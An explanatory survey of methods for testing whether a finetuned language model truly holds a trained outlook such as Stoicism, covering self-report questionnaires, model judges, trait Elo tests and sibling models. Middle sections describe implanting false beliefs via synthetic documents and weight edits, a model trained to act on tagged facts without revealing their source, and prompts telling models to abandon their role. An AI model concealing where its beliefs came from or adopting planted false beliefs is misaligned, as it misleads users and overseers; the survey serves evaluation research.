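A typical questionnaire asks the model to rate how far it agrees with statements about itself. A model tends to give much the same answers each time, which makes the results look trustworthy. Contreras (2026) checked such answers against behaviour in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. Earlier studies had used questionnaires written for people, so Contreras wrote 300 items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times and replied to 20 everyday prompts. Then 151 people rated a sample of the replies for the five traits the questionnaire measured.

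The self-descriptions were very consistent, but their correlation with the human ratings averaged only 0.09. Noise in the human ratings limited the correlation to a maximum of between 0.55 and 0.78, so noise explains little of the gap. For guardedness, the trait people rated most reliably, the correlation was −0.14. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, but people rated it as much more guarded. Verbosity had the highest correlation, at 0.40, though with 25 models even that could be chance.

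These correlations compare models with one another, whereas a trainer compares one model before and after training. A questionnaire might still detect that change, but it may not predict the model's advice. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) turned questionnaire statements into 2,262 situations in which a user needs advice and has two options. Models often agreed that people should think before acting, then recommended the impulsive option.

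Results also depend on how the questions are asked. Contreras tested the same tendencies with direct statements and with multiple-choice scenarios, and the two formats produced unrelated rankings of the models. Earlier studies that Contreras reviews found that paraphrasing can reverse a model's profile, and that answers become more socially desirable as the model is asked more questions. Asking each question in a new conversation, as in the survey of Llama's world-beliefs, avoids this drift but not the sensitivity to paraphrasing.

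Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, looked for conditions under which a model's self-description predicts its behaviour. They gave 11 models tasks that measured risk-taking, sycophancy, honesty about confidence, and implicit bias. General personality traits barely predicted behaviour. Answers to questions about the specific task predicted it better, with an average correlation of 0.40 on the first three tasks, about as high as for people.

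That result depended on the questionnaire and the task being in the same conversation, with the earlier answers still in the model's context. In separate conversations, the correlation for sycophancy fell from 0.47 to −0.07, while that for honesty fell only from 0.67 to 0.53. Across all the tasks, only two of the 11 models still showed a clearly positive relationship between their questionnaire answers and their behavior. Giving the models a persona in the prompt made their self-descriptions steadier but did not restore the relationship in any of the other nine. A model prompted to be a Stoic could therefore describe its philosophy consistently and still give ordinary advice.

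A questionnaire is still useful as a quick first check. Further tests are unnecessary if the trained model denies that virtue is the only good, but agreement shows only that the model has learned the sentence.

### Open answers and model judges

Free-form advice is closer to what users will see, but it needs grading. When there are hundreds of answers, a model judge usually does this.

A rubric that requires a score from 1 to 5 for "Stoic quality" leaves the judge to decide what quality means. Taubenfeld and colleagues gave their judge an easier job. For each situation they had written two opposing actions, and the judge only decided which one the model had recommended, or whether it had recommended neither. For a Stoic model, the trainer can break the doctrine into claims in the same way. Suppose a user writes that every publisher has rejected her novel:

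| Claim | Stoic position | What would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Publication is worth pursuing | Yes, by honest means | "Forget about publishers, they only corrupt writers" |
| Her happiness depends on it | No | "You won't be at peace until the book is out" |
| Where her good lies | In how she works and treats people | "What counts is being read" |

The judge marks each claim as supported, contradicted or absent, and quotes the sentence that decided it. "Absent" is separate from "contradicted" because a short answer can be sound without covering every doctrine. The judge should not know which version of the model wrote the answer, and it should read the answer in plain modern English so that it doesn't give credit for a solemn style.

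Some judges score more generously than others. In *StoicLLM*, the Gemini and Claude judges differed by nine points. Suppose one judge gives three versions of a model 31, 29 and 26 points, and another gives them 22, 20 and 17. The order of the versions and the differences between them are the same under both judges. The trainer should therefore report each judge's ranking, or each version's gain over the untrained model under the same judge.

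Scoring every answer several times helps less than one might expect. If a judge scores each of Q answers J times, and each answer is to a different question, the uncertainty in the average is:

standard error = √[(V + W/J) / Q]

Adding questions reduces the standard error more than scoring the same answers repeatedly. If the true variance between questions is 1 and the variance between the judge's repeated scores of the same answer is 0.5, then 50 questions scored once each give a standard error of 0.17. Scoring each answer three times lowers it to 0.15, while using the same 150 judgements on 150 different questions lowers it to 0.10. Sampling more answers to the same question also adds little, because the answers tend to agree. Even on dilemmas that divided people evenly, the models that Taubenfeld and colleagues tested usually recommended the same action more than 90 per cent of the time.

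Repeating the ratings or using a panel of judges doesn't remove a bias that all the judges share. Contreras used three model judges from different companies, and their ratings had an average correlation of 0.51 with people's. The judges' verbosity ratings mostly tracked length, with a correlation of 0.87, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. On responsiveness, which is roughly how well a model adapts to the user, the models' self-descriptions had a correlation of 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. This difference comes from one test that barely reached significance. If it is real, someone who checked a questionnaire only against model judges would wrongly conclude that the questionnaire and the judges were both accurate.

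A person therefore has to check some of the judge's grades. Taubenfeld and colleagues labelled 100 answers by hand and agreed with their judge on all of them, which makes an error rate above about 3 per cent unlikely. Their judge had an easy task, though, and recognising Stoic doctrine is harder. The person checking needs to know the philosophy, and should see equal numbers of answers that the judge passed and failed. Otherwise, if 90 of 100 answers are Stoic, a judge that passes everything will agree with an expert 90 times.

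The questions need checking as well. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) points out that many behavioural tests use items that nobody has independently shown to measure the intended trait. A trainer can write an ideal Stoic answer to each question and see whether people who know ancient philosophy can name the school it comes from.

### Which trait the model chooses

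Maiya and colleagues avoided self-description by making the model choose how to behave. Their revealed-preference test has five steps:

1. Draw two traits at random from a list of about 150 single words, such as "pedantic" and "supportive".
2. In a system prompt, tell the model to adopt one of the two for the whole conversation without revealing its choice.
3. Give it a random message from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots.
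4. Have a judge, GLM 4.5 Air, read the answer and decide which trait the model adopted.
5. Count that trait as the winner, and repeat until there are 25,000 judgements.

The wins and losses give each trait an Elo score, the kind of rating that chess players have. In the usual version of Elo, the expected chance that trait A beats trait B is:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) / 400))

A trait that is 200 points ahead should win about 76 per cent of the time. After each judgement, the winner gains points and the loser loses them, and an unexpected win changes the scores more. The method doesn't need many comparisons of every pair. A list of 150 traits makes 11,175 pairs, so 25,000 judgements cover each pair only about twice, but they compare each trait with others about 333 times.

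The researchers ran the test before and after character training and compared each score. They also tried three versions of the instruction, which asked the model to choose the trait it would most like to adopt, the one that felt most like itself, or one at random.

Before training, the three models had different preferences. Qwen was more methodical and formal, Llama more colloquial, and Gemma more excitable and even anxious. The average rank correlation between their lists of traits rose from 0.44 to 0.87 after all three were trained for the "loving" persona, a gentle character that cares for all living beings. The scores also spread further apart, so the models' preferences had become stronger.

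The test could also distinguish two similar personas, "loving" and "flourishing". The flourishing persona is candid and puts humanity's good first. Training for either persona made Llama less likely to choose traits such as arrogance. The constitutions describe only desired behaviour, so the drop in opposing traits suggests that the models learned more than the listed statements. The flourishing version moved more towards ethics and away from sycophancy, while the loving version became more contemplative and gentle. A trainer can use such a comparison to find a word in the constitution that produces unwanted traits.

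The main weakness is that the judge, GLM 4.5 Air, also wrote the chosen answers for training, so it may recognise gentleness more readily when it is expressed in its own style. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge the risk of circularity and recommend human raters and other judges. The rise from 0.44 to 0.87 also shows that the models came to resemble one another, which they could do by copying the same teacher's manner.

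Single-word traits are better for testing a character than a philosophy, because a Stoic and an Epicurean might both choose "calm" over "excitable". To test doctrine, the trainer could replace the words with short positions, such as "reputation is worth having but a good life doesn't need it" and "reputation is part of a good life". Ten positions make 45 pairs, so 2,000 judgements would cover each pair about 44 times. The user messages would then have to concern reputation, money or loss, because an explanation of entropy wouldn't show the model's view of reputation.

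### Telling the model to drop its role

In the revealed-preference test, the model still follows an instruction to adopt a trait. By contrast, Maiya and colleagues took 500 ordinary prompts and added instructions to ignore role-play and stop performing.

In one study, prompted personas broke more easily than finetuned ones. Steering with persona vectors held up much better than prompting on Llama and Gemma but did poorly on Qwen.

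Another test checked whether the trained model would use its persona after an earlier reply had not. The original model answered the user's first message in its usual generic assistant voice. The user then wrote "Tell me more", and the trained model had to continue. A model that merely matches the preceding text would continue in the generic voice. The researchers measured the result with an F1 score, which combines how many of a persona's replies the classifier found with how often its labels were correct, and has a maximum of 1.

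| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 after a lapse, distillation only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| F1 after a lapse, full training | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Full training judged more coherent than prompting | 89.2% | 93.4% | 56.5% |
| Full training judged more coherent than steering | 78.4% | 94.4% | 82.1% |

The last two rows come from a separate comparison, in which GLM 4.5 Air chose the more coherent of two replies. They help explain why a classifier score isn't enough, since a steered reply can be easy to recognise because it is absurdly exaggerated. For example, a Llama model steered towards sarcasm answered a question about vaccines with a rant in capitals and long chains of hyphenated words. Gemma's result against prompting is close to an even split, given a standard error of 6.2 points.

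A model can satisfy the classifier through its manner alone, so a trainer who is testing whether the model holds a philosophy should keep the adversarial instructions but replace the classifier with a judge that checks whether the answers match the philosophy's doctrine.

### How deep a belief goes

Slocum and colleagues come closer to testing belief itself with their belief-depth framework, which tests for generality, robustness and internal representations. They implanted 24 false facts of varying plausibility in Llama 3.3 70B, mostly one at a time.

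The tests of generality used tasks at increasing distances from the fact. For the claim that cakes bake at 450°F, one question was about safety rules in commercial bakeries and didn't mention the temperature. Another task was to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long the ovens last and therefore on how hot they run.

To test robustness, they told the model that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the fact, and had a second model argue against the fact for four turns. Making Qwen3 32B reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, had almost no effect on its belief. The answer it reached early in its reasoning rarely changed.

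The researchers looked inside the model using probes, which are simple classifiers trained on its activations. They trained a standard truth probe to distinguish ordinary true statements from false ones, then applied it to the implanted statements. They also trained a stricter, adversarial probe on implanted facts as well, so that it could use any direction that separated false implanted facts from true statements, and tested it on a fact left out of its training.

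They compared synthetic documents with a persuasive system prompt and with AlphaEdit, a method that directly rewrites the weights associated with particular facts:

| Test | System prompt | AlphaEdit | Synthetic documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use in related tasks and estimates | Mostly passed | Failed | Mostly passed |
| Resistance to doubt and debate | Failed | Failed | Passed, except for some blatant falsehoods |
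| Standard truth probe | Mostly passed | Did poorly | Mostly passed |
| Adversarial probe | Failed | Failed | Passed only for the most plausible facts |

The system prompt's results show that some of these tests can easily mislead. A model that uses a belief in many tasks, and even passes the standard probe, has given only weak evidence that it holds the belief unless it also keeps the belief when challenged.

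Critics go further and argue that a model that is only role-playing could pass the challenges too. A model prompted to pretend that honey spoils quickly, and never to drop the pretence, may defend the claim as firmly as a finetuned model does. Researchers should therefore also run every test on a model given that instruction, because a test that this model passes can't distinguish belief from pretence.

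Sutradhar and Roger tried to make Qwen3 8B believe any fact placed in a special tag in its prompt. They used reinforcement learning to reward the model for acting on the fact without naming the tag as its source, and the model's scores on several other tests also improved. But they warn that training a model on a measure of belief makes that measure harder to trust, because the model may have learned only to hide the source.

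A second test used a Jacobian lens, which translates activations from the middle of the model into the words they point towards. When the original model processed a tagged false fact, words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared often. In the trained model, they appeared about as rarely as for a true fact. Yet the trained model still gave way to repeated objections more often than models finetuned on the individual facts. Lack of internal doubt and resistance to argument are evidently different properties, so a trainer can't infer one from the other.

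Truth probes can also be unreliable, because finetuning can blur the distinction they rely on. In *What happens when you train models on false facts*, a probe on an 8-billion-parameter Llama scored plain truths an average of 0.88 higher than plain falsehoods before training. After finetuning on false facts, the gap was between 0.67 and 0.78. Training on ordinary conversations left the gap unchanged, but training on correct mathematics reduced it to 0.75, so a probe score can change because the training text is unusual. Slocum and colleagues similarly warn that their adversarial probe may have detected the many words for surprise in synthetic documents instead of disbelief.

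### From facts to values

Slocum and colleagues studied isolated facts, and they name connected systems of belief and beliefs about values as open questions. Their test of whether a model uses a belief in distant tasks is the easiest part of their framework to apply to a doctrine, because the trainer can look for the doctrine in the model's answers on the held-out topics.

*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that beliefs other than factual ones can spread to untrained subjects. The researchers trained ten open-weight models on short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Each reaction expressed one of six beliefs about the self, such as being incapable or being lovable, but almost never named it. They then tested the models on 96 situations, each with six possible replies,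 and counted the reply with the highest probability per token as the model's choice. In situations about subjects left out of the training, including how a person copes, what they remember and how they explain events, the models chose the reply expressing the trained belief 31 to 41 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent before training.

The belief also changed behaviour on unrelated tasks. The researchers repeated factual questions that the models had got right before training. Models trained to react as if they were incapable now replied "I don't know" roughly three to six times as often as those trained to react as if they were capable. The researchers predicted this from a theory of human psychology before they ran the test, which makes the result more convincing than a pattern found afterwards. The belief also remained when the researchers gave the model another role.

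Two of their controls are worth copying. First, they trained some models on neutral reactions to the same events, which alone raised the choice of "worthy" by 14 to 24 percentage points. With only a before-and-after comparison, they would have attributed the whole rise to the belief. Second, they described the belief to untrained models in the prompt. These models mostly preferred replies whose wording resembled the training text. Once the researchers controlled for that resemblance, the effect almost disappeared in the prompted models but remained in the trained ones. However, these were beliefs about the self, and ethical doctrines may spread less readily. Training on "unlovable" also raised the choice of "worthless" more than the choice of "unlovable".

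The test of resistance to challenge is harder to transfer from facts to ethical views. A model that abandons a true fact under pressure has made a mistake, but a person can abandon an ethical view for good reasons. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) holds that character beyond role-play consists of values that stay stable across situations and over time. A model with stable values should still respond to some arguments. A Stoic model should keep its position when a user only replies "I disagree", but it should change its advice when she points out that following it would leave her children without food, because Stoicism recognizes duties to family. The judge should therefore record whether the model changed its answer and why.

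Telling the model to rely on common sense works badly as a test of values. Common sense can lead a model trained on the wrong baking temperature for cakes back to the right one, but common sense about a good life usually includes money, health and reputation. Telling a Stoic model to rely on it therefore amounts to requesting a different philosophy. A fairer test is to give the model the strongest objection to a Stoic claim and ask whether it still accepts the claim.

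Truth probes transfer worst of all, because they are trained on statements that everyone agrees are true or false, such as facts about cities, and nobody has such a list for ethics. A probe might also respond to "virtue is the only good" because the model represents it as an accurate report of what Stoics taught. In a more promising method, Wu and colleagues found a direction in the activations associated with the trained belief and added it to a model that hadn't been trained on that belief. This reproduced part of the change that training had caused in the model's answers. The result is evidence that the direction influences behaviour, and a probe alone can't provide such evidence.

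### A minimum test plan for the Stoic model

The smallest useful test compares three versions: the trained model with no system prompt, the original model with no system prompt, and the original model with a detailed Stoic prompt and several examples. The prompted version is the control for pretence, so its prompt should also tell it to keep the view when a user objects. If the budget allows, a fourth version should be trained on text of similar style and length without the Stoic doctrine.

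1. Write about 100 questions on topics that the training left out. Don't mention Stoicism, philosophy or virtue. Include practical tasks, such as writing a speech for a colleague's retirement or ranking three job offers. Prefer questions on which the ordinary assistant would give a different answer. Advice to stay calm before an exam proves little, because almost any assistant would give it.

2. Ask each question in a new conversation. Have two judges from different companies label the claims in the answers, without knowing which version wrote them. Count evasions as failures. Slocum and colleagues dropped ambiguous answers from their results, which is reasonable for a fact but would hide the neutrality that the Stoic training is meant to remove.

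3. Continue every conversation in which the model gave a Stoic answer. First ask whether it is sure. Then present a serious objection, such as "Losing a child is obviously bad for the parent, whatever she decides to think about it." In a separate copy of the conversation, tell the model to ignore any role and answer as itself.

4. Have someone who knows Stoicism grade 100 of the answers, half of which the judges passed.

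A hundred questions are enough to detect a large difference, such as a rise from 50 to 70 per cent, but not a small one. The trainer should report the share of all questions that got a Stoic answer before and after the challenge. If the trainer reports only the share of Stoic answers that survived the challenge, a model that gives ten and keeps all ten will look better than one that gives 80 and keeps 70.

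If the trained model scores higher than the original but no higher than the prompted control, it has learned Stoic answers, but training has gained nothing over a prompt except the context space the prompt would use. If it matches the control on the questions but keeps to its Stoic answers better when challenged, training has added something the prompt did not. If it gives Stoic advice about job offers but writes the retiring colleague a speech about status and wealth, the doctrine hasn't spread beyond advice, and the next dataset needs more kinds of task. Even high scores on every part wouldn't show whether the model holds Stoicism or a similar view, unless the questions were written to distinguish them.

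## Testing whether the model separates the viewpoint from close neighbours

A model can score 80 per cent on a test of Stoicism without having learned how Stoicism differs from Epicureanism. Suppose the test has 60 questions. Stoics and Epicureans agree on 40 of them, such as whether to envy a richer friend, and the model answers 38 of those as both schools would. The other 20 are discriminating questions, which offer a Stoic answer and an Epicurean one, and the model picks the Stoic answer 10 times. Its total is 48 out of 60, or 80 per cent, but its score on the discriminating questions is no better than chance.

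A perfectly Epicurean model would still score 67 per cent on this test, because it would get all 40 shared questions right. Adding another 140 shared questions would raise its score to 90 per cent. The trainer should therefore report a separate score for each neighbour, based only on the questions that distinguish it from the target viewpoint.

Psychologists have the same problem when they measure personality. *Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations* (2025) uses their term, discriminant validity, which means that measures of different traits should not correlate strongly. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) reports that two ways of measuring the same trait agreed better than chance in 99 per cent of 360 tests on simulated personas. Only 68 per cent of the tests also met two stricter conditions,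 which required the two measures of one trait to agree more than measures of different traits did, both when those used different methods and when they used the same one. Creative imagination and intellectual curiosity, which psychologists usually treat as parts of the broader trait of openness, did worst on the stricter conditions.

It also helps to ask a judge which school an answer fits best instead of how Stoic it is. In *Knowing Which, Not How Much*, Attia and Chudziak (2026) asked seven models about eight parties in Japan and South Korea and checked the answers against coded party manifestos. When asked which of four parties emphasised an issue most, the models were right 58.1 per cent of the time, compared with 22.2 per cent for always guessing the same party. When asked to place one party on a four-level scale, they were right 22.4 per cent of the time, compared with 37.9 per cent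 for always choosing the lowest level. The study tested knowledge of parties, not the grading of texts, but it cites earlier findings that model judges are also more reliable when they compare two texts than when they score each alone.

Finding the closest school isn't enough either, because the next may be almost as close. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) compared six models with eight Swedish parties on 97 policy propositions. The Social Democrats were closest to every model, but after a correction for multiple comparisons, none of the 28 pairs of parties differed significantly in their distance from any model.

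### Five political positions

In *Adopting Beliefs or Superficial Mimicry?*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025) tried to train models to hold five neighbouring viewpoints in American politics: Progressive-Left, Left-Wing, Center, Right-Wing and Conservative-Right. Adjacent positions share many aims. For example, the Progressive-Left position is to ban fossil fuels immediately, while the Left-Wing position is to replace them over a decade.

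The researchers collected 250,760 statements by 447 politicians from OnTheIssues, a website that records politicians' views. They gave each politician an ideology score from 0 (left) to 1 (right), based on whose bills the politician co-sponsored in Congress, and used a clustering algorithm to divide the scores into five groups. GPT-4o then rewrote the statements as first-person opinions and wrote a question to go with each.

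They also built quintuplets, sets of five statements on one topic with one statement from each position. Another model estimated how strongly each two statements contradicted each other, from 0 to 1, and the researchers scored the quintuplet by adding up:

contradiction × weight, for each of the ten pairs of statements

The weight is −1 for adjacent positions, and for any other pair it is the number of steps between them. For example, a complete contradiction between Progressive-Left and Conservative-Right adds 4 to the score, while one between Progressive-Left and Left-Wing subtracts 1. The researchers produced 2,362 quintuplets by repeatedly swapping statements to raise the score.

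They finetuned Phi-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B in two stages. In the first stage, each model learned a broad left, right or centre position from party manifestos, congressional bills, and questions and answers. In the second, copies of these models learned the five specific positions from questions and answers and from quintuplets ranked as someone with the target position would rank them. This produced sibling models, which share a starting model and a training method but have different target viewpoints.

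The researchers tested each family on ranking statements, answering political questionnaires, and deciding whether to co-sponsor bills. They ran the tests on the original models with the position named in the prompt, and on the finetuned models both with and without it named.

#### Ranking statements

The models ranked the statements in the 20 per cent of quintuplets left out of training. The researchers compared siblings' rankings with Spearman's correlation, which for five statements is:

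ρ = 1 − D/20

D is the sum of the squared differences in rank. Identical rankings give a ρ of 1 and reversed rankings give −1. In a health care example from Paschalides and colleagues' poster, the Progressive-Left ranking starts with universal not-for-profit care and ends with private insurance. The Conservative-Right ranking starts with private insurance and puts universal care fourth. D is 38, so ρ is −0.9.

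Adjacent siblings gave mixed results. The preprint, *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, gives these correlations in its appendix:

| Model and pair | Original model, position named | Finetuned, position not named |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, Progressive-Left and Left-Wing | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3, Progressive-Left and Left-Wing | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3, Right-Wing and Conservative-Right | 0.45 | 0.78 |

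The main text and the appendix differ on two of these results. The main text gives a correlation of 0.45 for the finetuned Phi-2 pair and reports that the correlation for Llama's left-wing pair rose slightly. For the finetuned Mistral models, the correlation was 0.70 between Progressive-Left and Left-Wing, 0.41 between Center and Right-Wing, and 0.33 between Right-Wing and Conservative-Right.

Paschalides and colleagues treat a lower correlation between adjacent siblings as clearer separation, but they also cite Mistral's correlation of 0.70 as evidence of robust differentiation. The small p-values they report indicate that two models' rankings agree more than chance would explain, not that the models hold different positions.

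A low correlation between sibling models can also be a bad sign. Suppose the five statements run from left to right. A perfect Progressive-Left model ranks them 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. A perfect Left-Wing model puts statement 2 first, then 1 and 3 in either order, then 4 and 5. These two rankings have a correlation of 0.9 or 0.7, depending on the order of 1 and 3. A correlation of 0.32 could therefore mean that one or both models rank the statements partly at random. To rule this out, the trainer has to compare each model's ranking with the correct ranking for its own position, as well as with its siblings' rankings.

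The researchers also left out the hardest cases by selecting quintuplets with little contradiction between adjacent positions, so two neighbouring statements can be nearly interchangeable. In the health care example, two of the five statements say only that care should be affordable and accessible. A test of Stoicism instead needs statements on which neighbouring viewpoints disagree as clearly as possible. The models' training had also included ranking quintuplets from the same collection, so success may partly reflect familiarity with the task.

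#### Questionnaires and bills

The questionnaires were less like the training. On the economic scale of the Political Compass, which runs from −10 to 10, finetuning increased the average difference between Progressive-Left and Center from 2.44 to 7.38 points. The difference between Progressive-Left and Left-Wing grew only from 0.74 to 1.03, and the difference between Right-Wing and Conservative-Right from 0.44 to 1.88. Neither of these two differences was statistically significant after finetuning. Finetuning separated the centre from the moderate position on each side, but it didn't reliably separate the moderate position from the more extreme one.

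For the last test, each model decided whether to co-sponsor 1,000 bills, and the researchers calculated an ideology score from its choices, as they had for politicians. These are the scores on the left, with the position named only for the original models:

| | Progressive-Left | Left-Wing |
|---|---|---|
| Real members of Congress, average | 0.114 | 0.246 |
| Phi-2, original | 0.148 | 0.249 |
| Phi-2, finetuned | 0.238 | 0.361 |
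| Mistral, original | 0.121 | 0.201 |
| Mistral, finetuned | 0.227 | 0.337 |
| Llama 3, original | 0.111 | 0.222 |
| Llama 3, finetuned | 0.263 | 0.277 |

All three finetuned Progressive-Left models scored closer to the average Left-Wing politician than to the average Progressive-Left one. The finetuned Left-Wing version of Phi-2 scored closer to the Center average, 0.452, than to the Left-Wing one. The original models did better on these two viewpoints, with all six scores closest to the correct group. Finetuning helped some models and hurt others on the centre and right-wing viewpoints.

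Paschalides and colleagues conclude that finetuning greatly improves alignment with nuanced positions. Their evidence is good for broad positions but much weaker for adjacent ones. The bill test may also have made it too easy to tell left from right, because the prompt named the sponsor's party. A model could do this from the label alone, but the label can't help it distinguish two positions within the same party.

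Naming the ideology in the finetuned models' prompts made little difference overall. It sometimes made neighbouring models more alike, raising the correlation between Mistral's two right-wing models from 0.33 to 0.56. In the bill test, it moved Mistral's Progressive-Left score from 0.227 to 0.155, much closer to the real average, but barely changed either of Llama's left-wing scores. A trainer can also repeat the Stoic test with the school named in the prompt, to see whether this brings out a distinction missing from the model's default answers.

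### Rawls, Nozick and an invented world

Another weakness of familiar questions is that a model may have read the answers. In *Triangles, Justice, and AI*, Asghari and Biały avoided this by inventing a world of sentient geometric shapes. Shapes with fewer angles can join the ruling council more easily, and no shape chooses how many angles it has. The researchers asked seven models how to make this world just according to the political philosophers John Rawls and Robert Nozick.

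Rawls allows social and economic inequalities only if everyone has a fair opportunity to reach the better positions and the inequalities most benefit the worst off. Nozick accepts any distribution that arose through just acquisition and voluntary transfer, without violating anyone's rights. Both are liberals who care about individual freedom, but they judge the council differently.

Asghari and Biały graded the answers like student essays, on recalling the theory, applying it to the new case, and reflecting on the application. All seven models recalled Rawls's theory, but only four clearly recalled Nozick's. Five models applied Rawls's theory well, and four did so with Nozick's. Only QwQ 32B, a model trained to reason at length, questioned and revised its own answers.

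Some of the mistakes were confusions between neighbouring viewpoints. Qwen 2.5 7B credited Nozick with "justice as fairness" and the difference principle, which are both Rawls's. Llama 3.1 8B credited him with the maximin principle, which philosophers associate with Rawls because it aims to make the worst off as well off as possible. A judge who only checked for serious talk of justice and rights might have passed both answers.

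Unequal familiarity may explain why the errors ran in this direction. The researchers found that Llama 3.1 8B had a perplexity of 3.4 on a famous passage by Rawls and 8.5 on one by Nozick; lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better. Similarly, a small model asked for Cynicism might produce Stoicism, which is better known.

The study is small, with one case and two philosophers, and the researchers graded the answers themselves. The models date from late 2024. The prompts named each philosopher, so the test measured knowledge of the philosophers, not a trained view. Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B misread the case and treated fewer angles as a disadvantage. A judge should record misreadings separately, because they aren't evidence about doctrine.

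A trainer can adapt the method to Stoicism by inventing a case that doesn't name the school. For example, a spaceship's crew wakes for one year in every hundred, and a mechanic can spend hers on the ship's council or tending a garden with her friends. She would be good at council work, and the ship is in no danger. A Stoic would normally recommend the council, and an Epicurean the garden.

### Finding where the schools differ

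The trainer should begin with the four neighbours in the specification and add the original model's usual advice as a fifth, because the trained model can fall back on it. The trainer should then find specific disagreements between the viewpoint and each neighbour, using primary texts or reference works such as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A disagreement is useful if it changes the advice or the reason for it.

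Stoics favoured taking part in politics and Epicureans advised against it, but both allowed exceptions. Seneca remarks in *On Leisure* (Standard Ebooks) that each school can lead a person to a private life, though "by a different road". A question about someone in poor health or living under a corrupt government would therefore fail to separate the two schools unless the model also gives its reason.

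Seneca's own practice makes simple grading harder still, because a model that advises a user to leave politics and write something useful may be giving good Stoic advice. In his essay *On Peace of Mind*, Seneca describes seeking office to be useful to friends, fellow citizens and all mankind, but notes that Zeno, Cleanthes and Chrysippus recommended public life without entering it. In a letter to his friend Lucilius, he says that he has withdrawn from people so that he can help more of them. In another, he argues that the wise person's true commonwealth is the universe, so retirement from one city isn't retirement from public life.

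Stoic training texts also contain a good deal of Epicureanism. *Not as a Deserter But as a Spy* (2016) counts more than eighty references by Seneca to Epicurus, his doctrines or his followers, including over forty direct quotations. Seneca sometimes presents ideas he knows to be Epicurean as his own view. In one letter, available in AI-assisted translation on the website Roman Letters, he tells Lucilius to read what Epicurus wrote urging a friend to retreat from public business as fast as he can. A model trained on that passage could learn Epicurean advice in a Stoic's voice, so resemblance to Seneca is not a reliable test of whether the model's answers are Stoic.

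The specification lists the Stoics' disagreements with Cynics and Aristotelians, and the ancient sources add detail that helps in writing questions. Diogenes and other Cynics embraced poverty as a way to live freely and according to nature. Aristotle said nobody would call a man happy who had suffered like King Priam of Troy, who lost his sons and his city. He also thought a good person gets angry at the right people, for the right reasons and to the right degree.

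Modern self-help has no founding text or agreed doctrine, so the trainer has to choose a particular book or write a short description of the view, such as "the purpose of self-control is to feel better and succeed". Many self-help authors borrow Stoic techniques, so questions about technique won't separate self-help from Stoicism, but questions in which peace of mind conflicts with duty can.

| Neighbour | Case | Stoic answer | Neighbour's answer |
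|---|---|---|---|
| Epicurean | A healthy retired engineer would be good on the town council, but no crisis requires her | Stand, because she can be useful to the town | Stay out, because politics brings worry and she has friends and enough money |
| Cynic | Two jobs are equally honest and useful, and one pays twice as much | Take the better-paid one, though happiness doesn't depend on it | The extra pay is no reason to take it, since wealth gets in the way of freedom |
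| Aristotelian | A nurse learns that a colleague has been stealing patients' medicine | Report him, without anger | Report him, and feel as much anger as the wrong deserves |
| Self-help | A man would feel calmer if he stopped visiting his difficult, lonely father | Keep visiting, because peace of mind doesn't come before duty | Stop visiting, because he has to protect his own peace |

Each case in the table is designed to separate Stoicism from only one neighbour, and other schools may give the same answer as the Stoics. For example, an Aristotelian would probably also tell the engineer to stand, because Aristotle thought humans were naturally political. The trainer should write down every school's answer to each question and count the question only in comparisons between schools that answer it differently. Someone who knows ancient philosophy should check these answers before any model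 sees them.

### Writing enough questions

Forced-choice questions give the model two prepared answers and ask which is better advice. The answers should match in length and tone, use no school's vocabulary, and differ in only one doctrine. The trainer should present each question twice, swapping the order of the answers, and average the two results. A model that always picks the first answer will then score 50 per cent, the same as chance.

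Open questions about what the user should do and why can reveal an answer that neither prepared option contains. A model might pick the Stoic option from a pair but write self-help when it has to produce the advice itself, so the test needs both formats.

The 20 discriminating questions in the opening example are too few. If a model really gives the Stoic answer 70 per cent of the time, the usual formula for distinguishing that from guessing is:

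n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) / (0.7 − 0.5)]² ≈ 47

The 1.96 limits to about 5 per cent the risk that a guessing model will appear better or worse than chance. The 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. With 47 questions, the model needs at least 31 Stoic answers to count as better than chance.

With 20 questions, a model needs 15 correct answers to be distinguished from one that is guessing. A model whose true rate is 70 per cent will reach 15 only about 42 per cent of the time, so more than half of such models would look as if they were guessing. It takes only about 20 questions to distinguish a rate of 80 per cent from 50 per cent, but about 194 to distinguish 60 per cent from 50 per cent.

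The figure of 47 applies to each neighbour, so testing four neighbours takes up to 188 questions. One question can count towards two comparisons if both neighbours disagree with the Stoics on it. The 47 questions need to vary, because the formula assumes the answers are independent, and 47 versions of the choice between two salaries would mostly measure the same answer repeatedly. A model can beat chance without separating the viewpoints well, since at 70 per cent it still gives the neighbour's answer to three questions in ten.

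### Training sibling models

If judges attribute half of a Stoic model's answers to Stoicism, the training may have failed, or the schools may be hard to tell apart. Sibling models can help the trainer distinguish these explanations. Each sibling is a copy of the same starting model, trained on one neighbouring school with the same prompts, amount of data and plain style. The trainer can reuse the neighbour answers written as rejected examples for the Stoic model as chosen answers for the siblings.

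Researchers can try out a test on existing siblings before building their own. Maiya and colleagues released the weights of all eleven characters for each of their three models, including the similar "loving" and "flourishing" personas, which their trait test distinguished. Researchers can use these characters to check whether a pipeline separates similar personas, but not whether it separates philosophies.

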